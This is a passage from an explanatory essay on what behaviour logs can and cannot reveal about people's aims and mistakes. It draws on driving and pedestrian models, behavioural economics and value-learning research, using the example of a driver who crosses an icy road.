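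People tend to accept the same time gap more readily when the approaching car is faster. With a gap of 4.6 seconds, the slower car is 32 metres away and the faster one is 64 metres away. Earlier researchers described this as a bias in how people estimate arrival times.

Wang and colleagues considered two influences on crossing. The first is noisy vision, which makes it hard to judge a car's distance and speed. The second is an aversion to *looming*, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. They treated the aversion as part of the aim by subtracting

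c / (estimated time until the car arrives)

from the reward for crossing, where c is the strength of the aversion. They then used reinforcement learning to train simulated pedestrians to cross as well as they could with a given quality of vision and strength of aversion.

The table compares the simulated pedestrians with the participants. The last column gives the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower values are better in both columns.

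| Simulated pedestrian | Average error in mean crossing time | Akaike criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no aversion | 2.90 s | 2578 |
| Perfect vision, aversion | 0.94 s | 1227 |
| Noisy vision, no aversion | 1.30 s | 1215 |
| Noisy vision and aversion, fitted to each person | 0.34 s | 1146 |
| Noisy vision and aversion, one setting for everyone | 0.36 s | 1098 |

Noisy vision and aversion each improve the predictions greatly, and neither is clearly more accurate overall. The model with only noisy vision has the better Akaike score, but the one with only aversion predicts average crossing times better.

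More specific patterns distinguish aversion from noisy vision. With aversion alone, the simulated pedestrians accepted the same gaps whether the car was fast or slow. With noisy vision alone, they crossed more often in front of the faster car when it was 4.6 seconds away. But only aversion could explain why people cross sooner when a braking car is going to stop further from them. Wang and colleagues could compare these patterns because the experiment varied speed, time gap and stopping distance separately, which does not happen in ordinary traffic.

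They explain the effect of speed by noisy vision, which makes a slow car's arrival time harder to judge than a fast car's at the same time gap. Greater caution with slow cars is then a sensible response to that noise, so what looked like a bias may be the best that people can do. Among these 20 people, the effect on the share of gaps accepted was not statistically significant, but the effect on crossing times at 4.6 seconds was clear.

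We can learn less about individuals from the experiment. The last row of the table has the best Akaike score, which means that 14 decisions per person were too few to justify separate estimates of everyone's vision and aversion. The two can also offset each other, because in the combined model stronger aversion delayed crossing and noisier vision brought it forward slightly. Someone who crosses early might therefore see poorly or might mind approaching cars less than others do. Wang and colleagues had no separate measurement of participants' eyesight to check this against.

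### What emergencies show

A driver's aim is easier to guess in an emergency, because almost everyone wants to avoid a crash. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues built a simulated driver with several human limits and compared it with people in three kinds of emergency. *Active inference* is a theory that explains behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise. The simulated driver expects to make progress without crashing, so the prospect of a collision counts as very surprising.

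The simulated driver judges other vehicles by the size and growth of their images and cannot detect very slow growth. It expects other people to follow traffic rules, compares only a limited number of plans, and makes a new plan only once enough evidence has built up against the current one.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to decide on a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. A log would show only the total delay of 1.4 seconds, and a driver who perceived the braking faster but decided more slowly could have the same total.

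Comparing different emergencies helps separate these limits. When Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver detect even very slow growth in an image, it responded too early to distant braking cars, but its behaviour hardly changed when another vehicle came from the side. When they allowed instant pedal changes, it braked about 0.2 seconds sooner in all three situations, but there was no such effect on steering.

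In the second kind of emergency, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane. The human data came from a driving-simulator study, *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025). Most participants avoided a crash when the other car cut across their path at a steep angle or only partly entered their lane, but most crashed when it came at an intermediate angle.

The simulated driver also crashed in 82.3% of the intermediate cases. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, the rate fell to 51.6%, so limited planning accounted for some of the crashes. Removing its uncertainty about where the other car would go prevented all of them. But the same early swerve could have caused a crash if the other car had turned back into its own lane instead of staying on course.

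In the third emergency, a car turned into the driver's lane at an intersection without yielding. Nearly all the crashes disappeared when the simulated driver no longer expected other drivers to obey the rules. But without this expectation, the simulated driver was unrealistically cautious in normal traffic, so it would be misleading to call it a flaw. The expectation is usually correct and saves effort, like a Los Angeles driver's assumption that there is no ice on the road.

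The intersection was also the best test of the model, because Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the parameters by hand to fit the other two emergencies and did not change them for this one. The typical response times of the simulated driver and the participants still generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. This supports the model as a description of drivers in general, but the model uses one set of parameters for everyone, so it does not estimate any individual's limits.

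In one version of the intersection test, about 10% of participants crashed without any visible reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been distracted, which the model does not account for, but a record of the car's movements is not enough to confirm this.

### What driving logs leave out

The Waymo driving dataset that Banerjee and colleagues used has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours, according to its specification, *Motion*. It gives the position, speed, heading and size of surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ten times a second. It also includes maps, traffic-light states and some processed camera and laser data.

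The specification lists no data on where a driver was looking, how tired they were or why they were travelling. It also lists no steering or pedal movements, so Banerjee and colleagues had to generate their drivers' actions in a simulator. It can even be unclear whether a person was driving, because the data are an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving. A 20-second segment also cannot show whether someone crosses the same patch of ice every morning.

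Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, question whether the dataset is suitable for studying the behaviour of autonomous vehicles, because Waymo processed the data in undisclosed ways and did not publish the size of the measurement errors. Similar problems could affect research on human limits, since smoothing might remove a small, late steering correction that would have shown when a driver noticed something.

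Each kind of missing information leaves different explanations of the ice driver's behaviour open.

| Missing from the log | What we cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | Not looking at the ice and looking but accepting the risk |
| Fatigue | A lasting habit of inattention and one bad night |
| Purpose of the trip | Being late for something important and driving fast for fun |
| Grip of the road surface | Misjudging the ice and correctly judging that it was safe |
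| Trips on which nothing happened | A frequent oversight and a rare one |

The last gap is that the data may leave out mornings when the car didn't slip. Suppose a recorder saves a clip only when the car slips, and it slips on 40% of ice crossings. A driver who crosses the ice on 70 of 100 mornings will leave about 28 clips, and one who crosses it on 10 mornings will leave about four. Every clip from either driver shows a crossing. Without records of the other mornings, we cannot tell how often either driver overlooks the ice, or whether they avoid it when it is easier to see.

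Continuous logs, by contrast, include uneventful trips, but emergencies make up a tiny share of the data. Schumann and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for machine-learning models to learn human-like collision avoidance from driving data alone.

### What gaze data adds

Gaze recordings count as behaviour data, and they can distinguish a driver who looked away from one who was facing the hazard but responded slowly. *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances* (Svärd, Markkula and colleagues, 2021) uses such recordings to study 13 rear-end crashes and 39 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded everyday driving.

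In their model, a driver gradually accumulates evidence A that braking is necessary and brakes when it reaches 1:

rate of change of A = K × ε − M − C × A + noise

Here ε is how much faster the image of the car ahead is growing than the driver predicted, and K is how strongly the driver responds to that difference. M is other evidence, including how little the driver expects to have to brake, and C is the rate at which old evidence fades.

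Suppose the evidence grows by 0.5 per second, ignoring noise and fading, so the driver brakes after two seconds. If looking at a phone halves this rate, the driver brakes after four seconds. A drowsy driver with a lower K could also take four seconds while watching the road, and so could a driver with a higher M who did not expect the car ahead to stop. Gaze data can identify the driver looking at the phone, but it does not distinguish the other two from each other.

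Svärd and colleagues found that drivers seem to keep gathering evidence while they look away, probably through peripheral vision, but more slowly. In crashes where the driver had not looked away, a weak response to the growing image of the vehicle ahead may have been an important cause, which they suggest could be due to drowsiness or mistaken expectations. Gaze direction alone therefore doesn't show what a driver sees.

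Even these data have large gaps. Svärd and colleagues started with 46 crashes, but only 13 met their criteria. Most recordings lacked a brake pedal signal, so they used the car's deceleration to infer when the driver braked. The 52 events involved 49 drivers, which may be enough to learn about drivers in general but is far too little to learn one person's habits.

A model of attentive drivers can serve as a standard for comparison. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one that Waymo uses as a benchmark for its own vehicles. The model predicts the response times of people whose eyes are on the road when a conflict begins, and it predicts longer ones when the surprising event unfolds gradually. Comparing a driver with a single fixed reaction time could make a normal response to a slowly developing hazard look like inattention.

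Gaze data could replace some of the guesswork about construals in Banerjee and colleagues' formula. If we knew exactly which objects a driver had considered, we would not need to add up the probabilities for all possible construals. We could learn about the driver's biases from the choice of objects. Given that choice, the driver's actions would depend on the aims but not on the bias weights, which should make it easier to infer the aims and bias weights together.

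Real gaze data would not fully show what a driver noticed, because people can look at something without noticing it. If an eye tracker shows that the driver who crossed the ice never looked towards it, an oversight becomes more likely. If the driver looked straight at the ice and kept going, they may still have failed to recognise it, misjudged the grip, been unable to plan a way round in time, or crossed it on purpose.

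Looking away can also be deliberate. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* models a driver who looks away from the road to do something they want to do, such as texting. If this driver misses ice on the road, the cause is a limit on perception, but the limit applies because they preferred to look at the phone. A gaze recording would show the glance, but we would still have to decide whether to treat it as a mistake or as part of what the driver wanted.

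## Which patterns in behaviour mark an action as a mistake?

If a driver steers off a patch of ice as soon as the wheels touch it, most people would infer from this pattern, without asking, that the driver had not meant to be there. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes mistakes as actions that people would avoid if they fully understood the consequences. A log doesn't directly record whether an action meets that description, but it can contain patterns that often accompany mistakes. Each pattern is evidence only under an assumption, usually that the person's aim stayed the same while something else changed.

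### Correcting the action

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) mentions American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know traffic comes from the right. A visitor who hears a horn and jumps back has reversed the decision within a second. To treat the jump as a sign of a mistake, we have to assume the visitor did not want to be in front of the car a second earlier either, which is easy to accept because aims rarely change so quickly.

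Slower corrections could also mean that the person has changed their mind. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) dealt with this by first giving people an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke a rule they had picked. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. This is better evidence of a mistake than a revised choice alone, but it depends on participants stating which rules they want to follow, which an ordinary behaviour log doesn't record.

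Even when a driver quickly corrects a slide, the slide may have been deliberate. A driver sliding on ice for fun may steer off it because a police car has appeared, and the log might look just like a startled driver's. The lack of a correction is even weaker evidence that the slide was intended, since a driver who never notices the ice has no reason to correct anything.

### Improving with practice or information

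Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice on 18 of 20 mornings in December, 9 of 20 in January and 1 of 20 in February. If the driver's preferences stayed the same, the natural explanation is that the driver has learned to spot the ice. But someone who enjoyed sliding at first and then got bored would leave the same record. The driver's behaviour on a new road might distinguish the two explanations, because a driver who has learned to look for ice should avoid it there as well, while a bored driver might enjoy a fresh patch.

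Better information can have the same effect as practice. The simulator drivers, for example, slowed down once they were warned about ice they could not see. Here we have to assume that the warning changes only what drivers know. A driver who enjoys sliding may also slow down at a warning light, because a passenger who saw it too would object.

Some mistakes persist despite long experience, so a system that counted only errors that shrink with experience would miss them. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug, with real money and real doses. Those who currently had enough of the drug offered significantly less than those who were short of it. Both groups were pricing the same future situation, so their current state seems to have distorted their judgement.

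Repeating an action can also change what a person wants. A teenager may smoke more each month because addiction has changed their preferences, rather than because they have learned how good smoking is.

### Betting against known odds

Kőszegi and Rabin propose a more direct way to detect false beliefs, which has three steps:

1. Find choices that amount to bets on some event, and assume little more than that the person prefers more money to less, whether or not the event happens.
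2. Compare the belief that these bets imply with the true odds.
3. If the two differ, look for a general theory of the mistake that also explains what the person does elsewhere.

In one example, a person has just seen a coin land on heads three times and must choose between two bets on the next flip. The first pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the second pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The person takes the second. With a fair coin, the first bet is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50. For someone who wants the highest average payoff, the second bet makes sense only if the chance of tails is above 35/65, or about 54%. After three tails, the same person bets on heads, and before any flips they take the bet with the higher average payoff. This pattern reflects the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of one result, the other is due.

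It would be harder to learn anything else about the person if we supposed instead that they enjoy betting on a change. Suppose that after three heads, they prefer a bet that gives four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. If they think tails is due, they are giving up a piece of fruit to make oranges the likelier prize, so they must like oranges better. If they just enjoy certain bets, we can't reliably infer from this choice which fruit they prefer. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people's behaviour can reveal preferences that it fails to satisfy.

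The method could also help with more important questions, such as why small investors often trade so much that the costs seriously reduce their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate the shares they buy. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest offering them bets on those shares. Investors who bet that their new shares will beat the others are probably misjudging them.

The first step fails if the event affects how much the person needs money. An investor who would be poor after a crash has a reason to bet on one even if they don't expect it to happen.

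Economists who dislike such assumptions might prefer to treat every choice as correct. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that even this is not enough to learn what is good for a person. They imagine someone with the following utilities:

u(death, with no alternative) > u(cake, with death available) > u(death, with cake available)

This person chooses cake over a painful death every time, yet would be happiest if somebody imposed death on them. Offering them a choice between having the option of cake and not having it doesn't reveal this, because both outcomes are still available. More generally, any behaviour is compatible with any claim about which situations are good for a person, even if the person is perfectly rational. We reject the example because of what we know about people, just as we rejected the driver who likes ice only when it has no warning sign.

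### Details that should not matter

A choice that changes with the wording or layout of the options looks like a mistake if the person has no reason to care about the change. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* compares three such changes, all of which affect how much people would pay for chocolates.

| What differs | Effect on the price | Is this a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| A number from the buyer's social security card, which the buyer has just considered as a price | Higher numbers lead to higher offers | Almost everyone says yes |
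| The seller's manners | People pay a rude seller less | People disagree |
| The taste of the chocolates | People pay more for delicious ones | Almost everyone says no |

The first row is the anchoring experiment mentioned earlier. Armstrong did not test the other two but is confident about the results.

In all three cases, one detail changes and the price changes with it. A system that looked only for this pattern would have to classify them all the same way. People distinguish them because they have similar ideas of what a buyer of chocolates cares about. Armstrong hopes to use these shared models of other people to infer preferences, which would supply an assumption that the prices alone don't provide. This approach would help least with cases like the rude seller, where people's judgements differ.

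Bernheim and Rangel suggest another way to separate features of an option from features of the choosing, which is to imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the car. A number that the chooser has just heard is a feature of the choosing, which Bernheim and Rangel call an *ancillary condition*. For the number and the taste, this test gives the same answer as most people would. The rude seller is still difficult, since the answer may depend on whether the buyer has to deal with the seller in person. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may classify features differently.

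Misleading cases often involve default options. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) summarises work by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, who warn that people's choices may not match their preferences when they choose passively or face a complex decision. For example, employees may stay in a pension plan because their employer enrolled them in it. But an employee may also take the default as advice from someone who knows more about pensions, in which case following it can be sensible.

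When a decision is complex, there can be a defensible case both for and against calling it a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but nothing when there are thirty. The large display may have overwhelmed the shopper, who would have been happier with the strawberry jam, or taking nothing may have been best, since that is what the shopper chose. Bernheim and Rangel think the choices alone support either judgement.

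### Paying to prevent an action

People sometimes give up money or options to stop themselves from doing something later. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who bets that they will exercise rather than watch television, but always watches television. If allowed to decide in advance, the person would rule out television. The lost bets show a false belief about their own behaviour, and the wish to rule out television suggests that watching it is a failure of self-control.

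The bet must be too small to influence the choice, or the person might use it as an incentive. Someone who ends up watching television 75% of the time could sensibly bet on exercising, losing on most days in return for some extra motivation. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have not found a way to measure beliefs in such unpredictable cases.

Treating the later action as the mistake also assumes that people understand their interests better in advance than at the time. This assumption is doubtful in another of their examples, in which a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit herself to this if she could, but chooses to have them during labour. Her earlier choice was better if she lacked self-control, but the later one was better if she could not imagine the pain beforehand. Both explanations fit her behaviour, and they imply opposite advice to a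 doctor.

A person's failure to protect themselves from temptation is also ambiguous. Someone who would be happier without sweets in the house may keep them because they wrongly expect to resist them. They may also know that they will give in, but find it humiliating to admit that they need protection. According to Kőszegi and Rabin, an observer cannot tell from simple choices which explanation is correct.

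Bernheim and Rangel found that letting a person decide which of their conflicting choices should count doesn't settle the matter. The person would have to decide in advance, and we wanted to know whether advance choices deserve more trust. Asking for another decision about that decision would raise the same question again.

### Conflicts with other behaviour

An action may also look like a mistake because it conflicts with what the person reliably does elsewhere. In the conversation about the person who eats cake and wears a seat belt, Filan pointed out that eating a few slices of cake is weak evidence that someone doesn't care about living a long life, even if we assume that people act perfectly. Someone can care about living longer and still think that cake is worth a small risk.

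We can use invented numbers to see when there is a real conflict. Suppose a person assigns v points to an extra minute of life.

| Action | Immediate effect | Expected effect on lifespan | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a slice of cake | 20 points of pleasure | 10 minutes lost | v is below 2 |
| Fastening a seat belt | 1 point of nuisance | 5 minutes gained | v is above 0.2 |
| Going to an exercise class | 30 points of discomfort | 10 minutes gained | v is above 3 |

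Any value of v between 0.2 and 2 explains both the cake and the seat belt, but the exercise class conflicts with the cake. If the person also takes unpleasant medicine and gives up smoking, with similar implications for v, the cake begins to look like the exception. Observing many situations helps show which actions fit a single aim.

But we can only call the cake a mistake if we assume that a minute of life has the same value however the person gains or loses it. A system can always avoid calling it a mistake by making the finer distinctions that Shah described. For example, it could value minutes lost to cake at 1 point and minutes gained by exercise at 4. If the person then refuses cake on a Monday, it could give cake on Mondays a separate value. Shah said we don't want such systems to do this.

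Bernheim and Rangel describe the extreme case, in which every feature of a situation counts as part of the option, so each option is available on only one occasion. No two choices could then conflict, but no choice would provide any guidance about another. A similar difficulty arises when looking for a consistent set of choices and ignoring the exceptions. Every choice is consistent when taken by itself, so somebody has to decide how large the set must be.

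Following the majority of a person's choices is not reliable either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the result depends on how we count situations, and that the rare situation may be the one in which the person understood the options best. The driver crossed the ice on 70 dark mornings and avoided it on 30 light ones, so a majority rule would treat the detours as the mistakes.

### Competent preferences

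Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, offers a way to limit these ever finer distinctions in a series of essays that ends with *Goodhart*. Steiner calls a preference *competent* if treating the person as an agent with that preference predicts their behaviour well in many situations, relative to the size of the model. One possible measure is

competence = bits saved in predicting behaviour − bits needed to describe the model.

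In the cake example, suppose one model assumes that the person values every minute of life equally but has a weakness for cake within reach. A second model assumes that the person values a minute differently depending on how it is lost. If the second model takes 40 more bits to describe and its better predictions save only 15, it scores 25 bits lower. It would score higher if those distinctions kept improving the predictions until they had saved more than 40 bits.

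Steiner gives the example of preferring two bananas to one. This preference is competent if it helps to predict what someone does at different times of day and in different circumstances. It is less competent if the person's answer depends on the order in which they heard the arguments for and against. Someone who has only ever received one banana can still competently prefer two, if that preference explains how they react to their disappointments.

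This resembles the preference for simple explanations that Kokotajlo defended, but Steiner also requires the model to describe an agent. Without that requirement, the best predictor of a person might contain nothing that corresponds to a preference. The model also has to include some human limits. People don't take the physically possible actions that would cure cancer, but nobody would infer from this that they like cancer. Steiner relies on common sense to decide which actions were really available.

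Steiner also cautions that competence measures how useful a preference is for prediction, whereas people may care deeply about something they are confused about. Competent preferences also often conflict, as when someone wants both bacon and a slim figure. In *Goodhart*, Steiner says that competence does not easily capture much of what people would consider bad behaviour in a system that learns their values. The problem of finding the agent-like models within a larger model of the world remains unsolved.

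Steiner also rejects the assumption that there is one true set of values to discover. Several models may fit the same person about equally well, and they may match in ordinary situations but differ in unusual ones. Steiner would have an AI system avoid pushing the world into such unusual situations, and would let people's views about how they want to be modelled influence the choice of model.

Competence cannot rule out the double negative either, so the definition of an agent has to exclude planners that look for the worst result.

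### Ranking options without identifying the mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel ask how much we can say about a person's interests without overruling any of their choices. They call an option x *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold in every situation the analyst accepts as a guide to the person's interests.

For example, a driver choosing between two routes takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. With all three routes open, the driver takes A. No ordinary ranking fits these choices, because the pairwise choices form a cycle. But the driver never takes B when A is open, or C when B is open, so A P* B and B P* C. A and C remain unranked because the driver has taken each while the other was open.

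Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person is willing to choose something in every situation, and that every finite set of options occurs in at least one accepted situation. They then prove that P* never contains a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. They also prove that P* compares more pairs than any other ranking that never places a chosen option below something else on offer. If the choices satisfy the standard rules of consistency, P* is the same as the usual ranking.

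Because P* never overrules a choice, it often fails to rank the options. If a driver goes round the ice on most trips home but crosses it after night shifts, neither route is unambiguously chosen over the other. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to exclude the trips after night shifts given evidence that the driver had misunderstood the options or failed to process the available information. This evidence might come from neuroscience or from a simple test of what the driver knew.

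They define a mistake as a choice in an excluded situation that conflicts with choices in the remaining ones. Once we exclude the trips after night shifts, the driver unambiguously chooses the clear road, so the crossings count as mistakes. But the driver may also cross because a night shift makes getting home quickly more important, in which case the exclusion discards a real preference.

### When overlooking something is worthwhile

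Some errors result from a reasonable decision about where to direct attention. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, observes that ordinary choice data mix up what people like and what they perceive. Records that include the true state of the world at each choice can help separate them. Caplin and Mark Dean worked out which errors are compatible with the best possible use of costly attention, and how far those errors reveal its cost. The basic version of their test assumes that the payoffs and the probability of each state are known.

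A hypothetical driver uses a road that is icy on half of all mornings. The driver gains 10 points by crossing when the road is clear, nothing by crossing when it is icy, and 6 points by taking a detour in either case. In the records, the driver crosses on 20% of icy mornings and 80% of clear ones.

The first condition is that the driver could not gain by switching from one action to another every time they take it. When this driver crosses, the chance of ice is 20%, so crossing is worth 8 points on average, compared with 6 for the detour. When the driver takes the detour, the chance of ice is 80%, so crossing would have been worth only 2. The driver therefore meets the condition, despite crossing on one icy morning in five. A driver who crossed on 80% of icy mornings and 20% of clear ones would not meet it, because each crossing would be worth only 2 points on average. The effort of attention,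 however great, could not explain this. Either the driver would be making some other mistake, or the assumed payoffs would be wrong, perhaps because the driver likes driving on ice.

The second condition is that the driver could not increase the total payoff across situations with different payoffs by moving attention from one to another. The first driver earns an average of 7 points per morning by looking and would earn 6 by always taking the detour, so looking costs this driver at most 1 point if not looking costs nothing. Now suppose that all the payoffs are halved, and the driver stops looking and always takes the detour. Looking would have raised the average payoff from 3 to 3.5, so it must cost at least 0.5 points.

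A driver who looked only when the payoffs were small would fail the second condition. The driver's average payoffs in the two situations would add up to 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 points, whereas the same amount of looking when the payoffs were larger would give 7 + 3 = 10.

The effort of looking is thus equivalent to losing between 0.5 and 1 point, and observing the driver in more situations could narrow this range. The estimate is useful for deciding how to assist the driver, since a clear warning sign would save that effort. But it depends on knowing what the driver gains and loses on each route. If we had to infer these payoffs as well, a liking for ice could again explain the driver's choices.

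### Why impatience is hard to measure

Short-sightedness is hard to identify as a mistake because choices may not reveal how much weight a person gives to the future. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) considers people who repeatedly choose from a fixed list of options and have correct expectations about how their situation will develop. Each option's utility has a part that depends on the observed situation and a random part that only the person sees. Researchers observe the situations and how often people choose each option.

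To work out the utilities from these data, researchers first have to fix three things:

- the discount factor
- the probability distribution of the random part
- the present and future utility of one option, which serves as a reference

Magnac and Thesmar proved that, once these are fixed, exactly one set of present utilities for the other options fits the data. Fixing them differently would give another set that fits equally well. Any pattern of choices made by people who care about the future could therefore also be made by people who ignore it completely.

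Deciding whether to fit winter tyres is a simple case. With the usual noisy-choice formula and β set to 1, the logarithm of the odds that a driver fits them today is

u + γ × F,

where u is the immediate utility of fitting them, F is the later benefit and γ is the discount factor. If the driver fits them half the time, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. With a later benefit of 10 points, a discount factor of 0.9 implies that fitting the tyres is a nuisance worth 9 points. A discount factor of zero implies that it is no nuisance at all. On the first account, the driver often has a good reason to wait, while on the second, the driver is ignoring the winter ahead.

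An *exclusion restriction* can help settle this, though more data of the same kind will not. It assumes that a variable affects one part of the decision but not another. For example, a forecast of a hard winter might raise the later benefit from 10 to 12 points without making the tyres harder to fit. If the share of drivers who fit them then rises from 50% to 73%, the log odds have risen by 1, which is half the 2-point increase in benefit, so the discount factor is 0.5.

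Real applications are harder because researchers must also estimate the later benefits. Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) shows that, in models with a final period, exclusion restrictions generally narrow the possible discount factors to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. It also notes that without such restrictions, no choice data could prove this kind of model wrong.

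An exclusion restriction can be false. Many drivers might go to the garage at once after the forecast, so that fitting the tyres means a long wait. Fewer drivers would then respond to the forecast, and a researcher who did not know about the queue would conclude that drivers cared less about the future than they do.

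## What do stated goals and other outside knowledge add?

The simplest way to find out whether the ice driver wants to avoid ice is to ask. A truthful "yes" rules out that the driver enjoys sliding, and also that the driver likes only unmarked ice, which no amount of driving data could distinguish from overlooking it. We still wouldn't know which limit causes the crossings, but the log is much more useful for finding out once we know the aim.

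An answer can also tell us about aims the person did not mention. A driver who says they go slowly because of the baby in the back probably also wants the car to be warm. De Font-Reaulx proposes this kind of inference from one value to another. Words can also convey reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises representing human values as preferences, because preferences leave out much of what those values mean. For example, a driver who calls the icy road "reckless" has told us something that a ranking of routes would not contain.

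### Learning the limit where we know the aim

We can measure a limit in a task where we know the person's aim, then use the result in tasks where we don't, as in Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method. Suppose one road on a practice course is worth 10 points more than the other, and a driver takes the better road 88% of the time. The noisy-rationality formula gives β = ln(0.88/0.12)/10, or about 0.2. If the same driver takes the shorter of two roads to work 73% of the time, the shorter road is worth ln(0.73/0.27)/0.2, or about 5 points more to them. From the drives to work alone, we could learn only the product of β and the difference in value.

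*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of calibration on simulated people moving around a grid. The system first estimated β from five responses to each of four known reward functions. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people acted very randomly, using the estimated β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and almost as well as knowing the true β.

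This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward function, because the proof assumes complete knowledge of the policy and allows rewards of any size. Ghosal and colleagues' system had five responses and 1,000 candidate reward functions. With so little data, overestimating β is dangerous. Suppose a driver once takes a road that is 10 points worse by their own standards. If β is 0.2, the driver is about 7 times less likely to take this road than the better one. If the system assumes that β is 1, it calculates that the driver is 22,000 times less likely to do so, and a single slip almost rules out the driver's true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing too low rather than too high.

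Although β is meant to describe random errors, calibrating it also improved the inferred rewards for people with some systematic biases, such as short-sighted people and those who cared mainly about the most intense moment. It did not help with optimists and pessimists, because their best-fitting β varied a lot from one aim to another. An estimate of a limit carries over to a new task only if the limit has a similar effect there.

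In a small study with seven real people, calibration improved what the system learned from watching them move through a slippery grid. The researchers gave the participants reward functions to work towards. Ghosal and colleagues admit that it may often be difficult to get people to adopt a chosen goal. For example, a driver on a practice course may try to score well but care more about not looking foolish.

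### An answer is also behaviour

People's reports about themselves can be wrong. A driver may have forgotten sliding on ice last winter, or may describe themselves as careful because they would like to be. Two people who dislike ice equally may also rate it differently, one giving it 2 out of 10 and the other 5. Even a button press that seems to have an obvious meaning can be misread. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that Twitter users pressed "Favorite" to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation, as well as to show that they liked it.

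Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, objects more fundamentally that making a statement is itself behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. Suppose a driver says "I hate ice" and then drives across it. One of the simplest explanations is that the driver is fully rational, likes ice and likes saying otherwise. We don't take a dishonest politician's speech literally either. Adding everything that everyone has ever said to the behaviour data would not remove this ambiguity.

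We therefore need a rule for interpreting what people say. A comment on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* imagines teaching an alien about human motivation with ten examples. One is that if a person in a normal state of mind says they want to do something, they are probably motivated to do it. Most people would accept this modest assumption, but it is about people in general, and nobody could derive it from the driver's log.

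In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people give more weight to the future when they state their preferences than when they act. If a driver crosses the ice but disapproves when shown a recording, the difference may reveal a bias, provided the driver's aims and beliefs were the same both times. But it doesn't show which response was biased, because the driver may disapprove only to make a good impression. Martin accepts that somebody would still have to label some biases, but hopes fewer labels would be enough.

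### How people explain one another

When people judge that the ice driver made a mistake, they draw on a shared habit of explaining each other's actions. The five explanations listed at the beginning, such as not seeing the ice or being in a hurry, also came from this habit rather than from a log.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong's *preference stance* instead aims to find out what a person wants so that we can help them get it, and it allows for the person to be irrational.

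On this view, the stance feels like a fact because everyone takes it towards everyone else in much the same way. We use our own minds as models of other people's, which works well because their minds are similar. People once modelled the weather this way too, and concluded that thunder was an angry god. "Thor is angry" seems simple to a human, but it is a very complicated theory for anything without a human understanding of anger. Armstrong thinks the same is true of our explanations of each other.

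A reader, Veedrac, objected that a preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is as real as anything else. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can choose a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, so a machine that maximised the number might cool everything down, but some things would still be hotter than others. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific preferences to us, but that it is enough that we can define them using our own empathy and self-reflection.

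The disagreement makes little practical difference in the driver's case. If preferences are facts about feelings, the log doesn't record those feelings, and if they are interpretations, someone still has to interpret the logged behaviour.

*The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012) attributes the advantage of theory of mind to extrapolation, since what we learn about someone's preferences in one case helps us predict their behaviour in a new one.

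### Do people work backwards from a model of choice?

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, tested whether people infer preferences roughly as inverse planning does. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested the person liked one particular candy. Someone who gives up four other candies to get it probably likes it a lot, but someone who takes a bag of four that includes it over a bag with one other candy may just want more candy.

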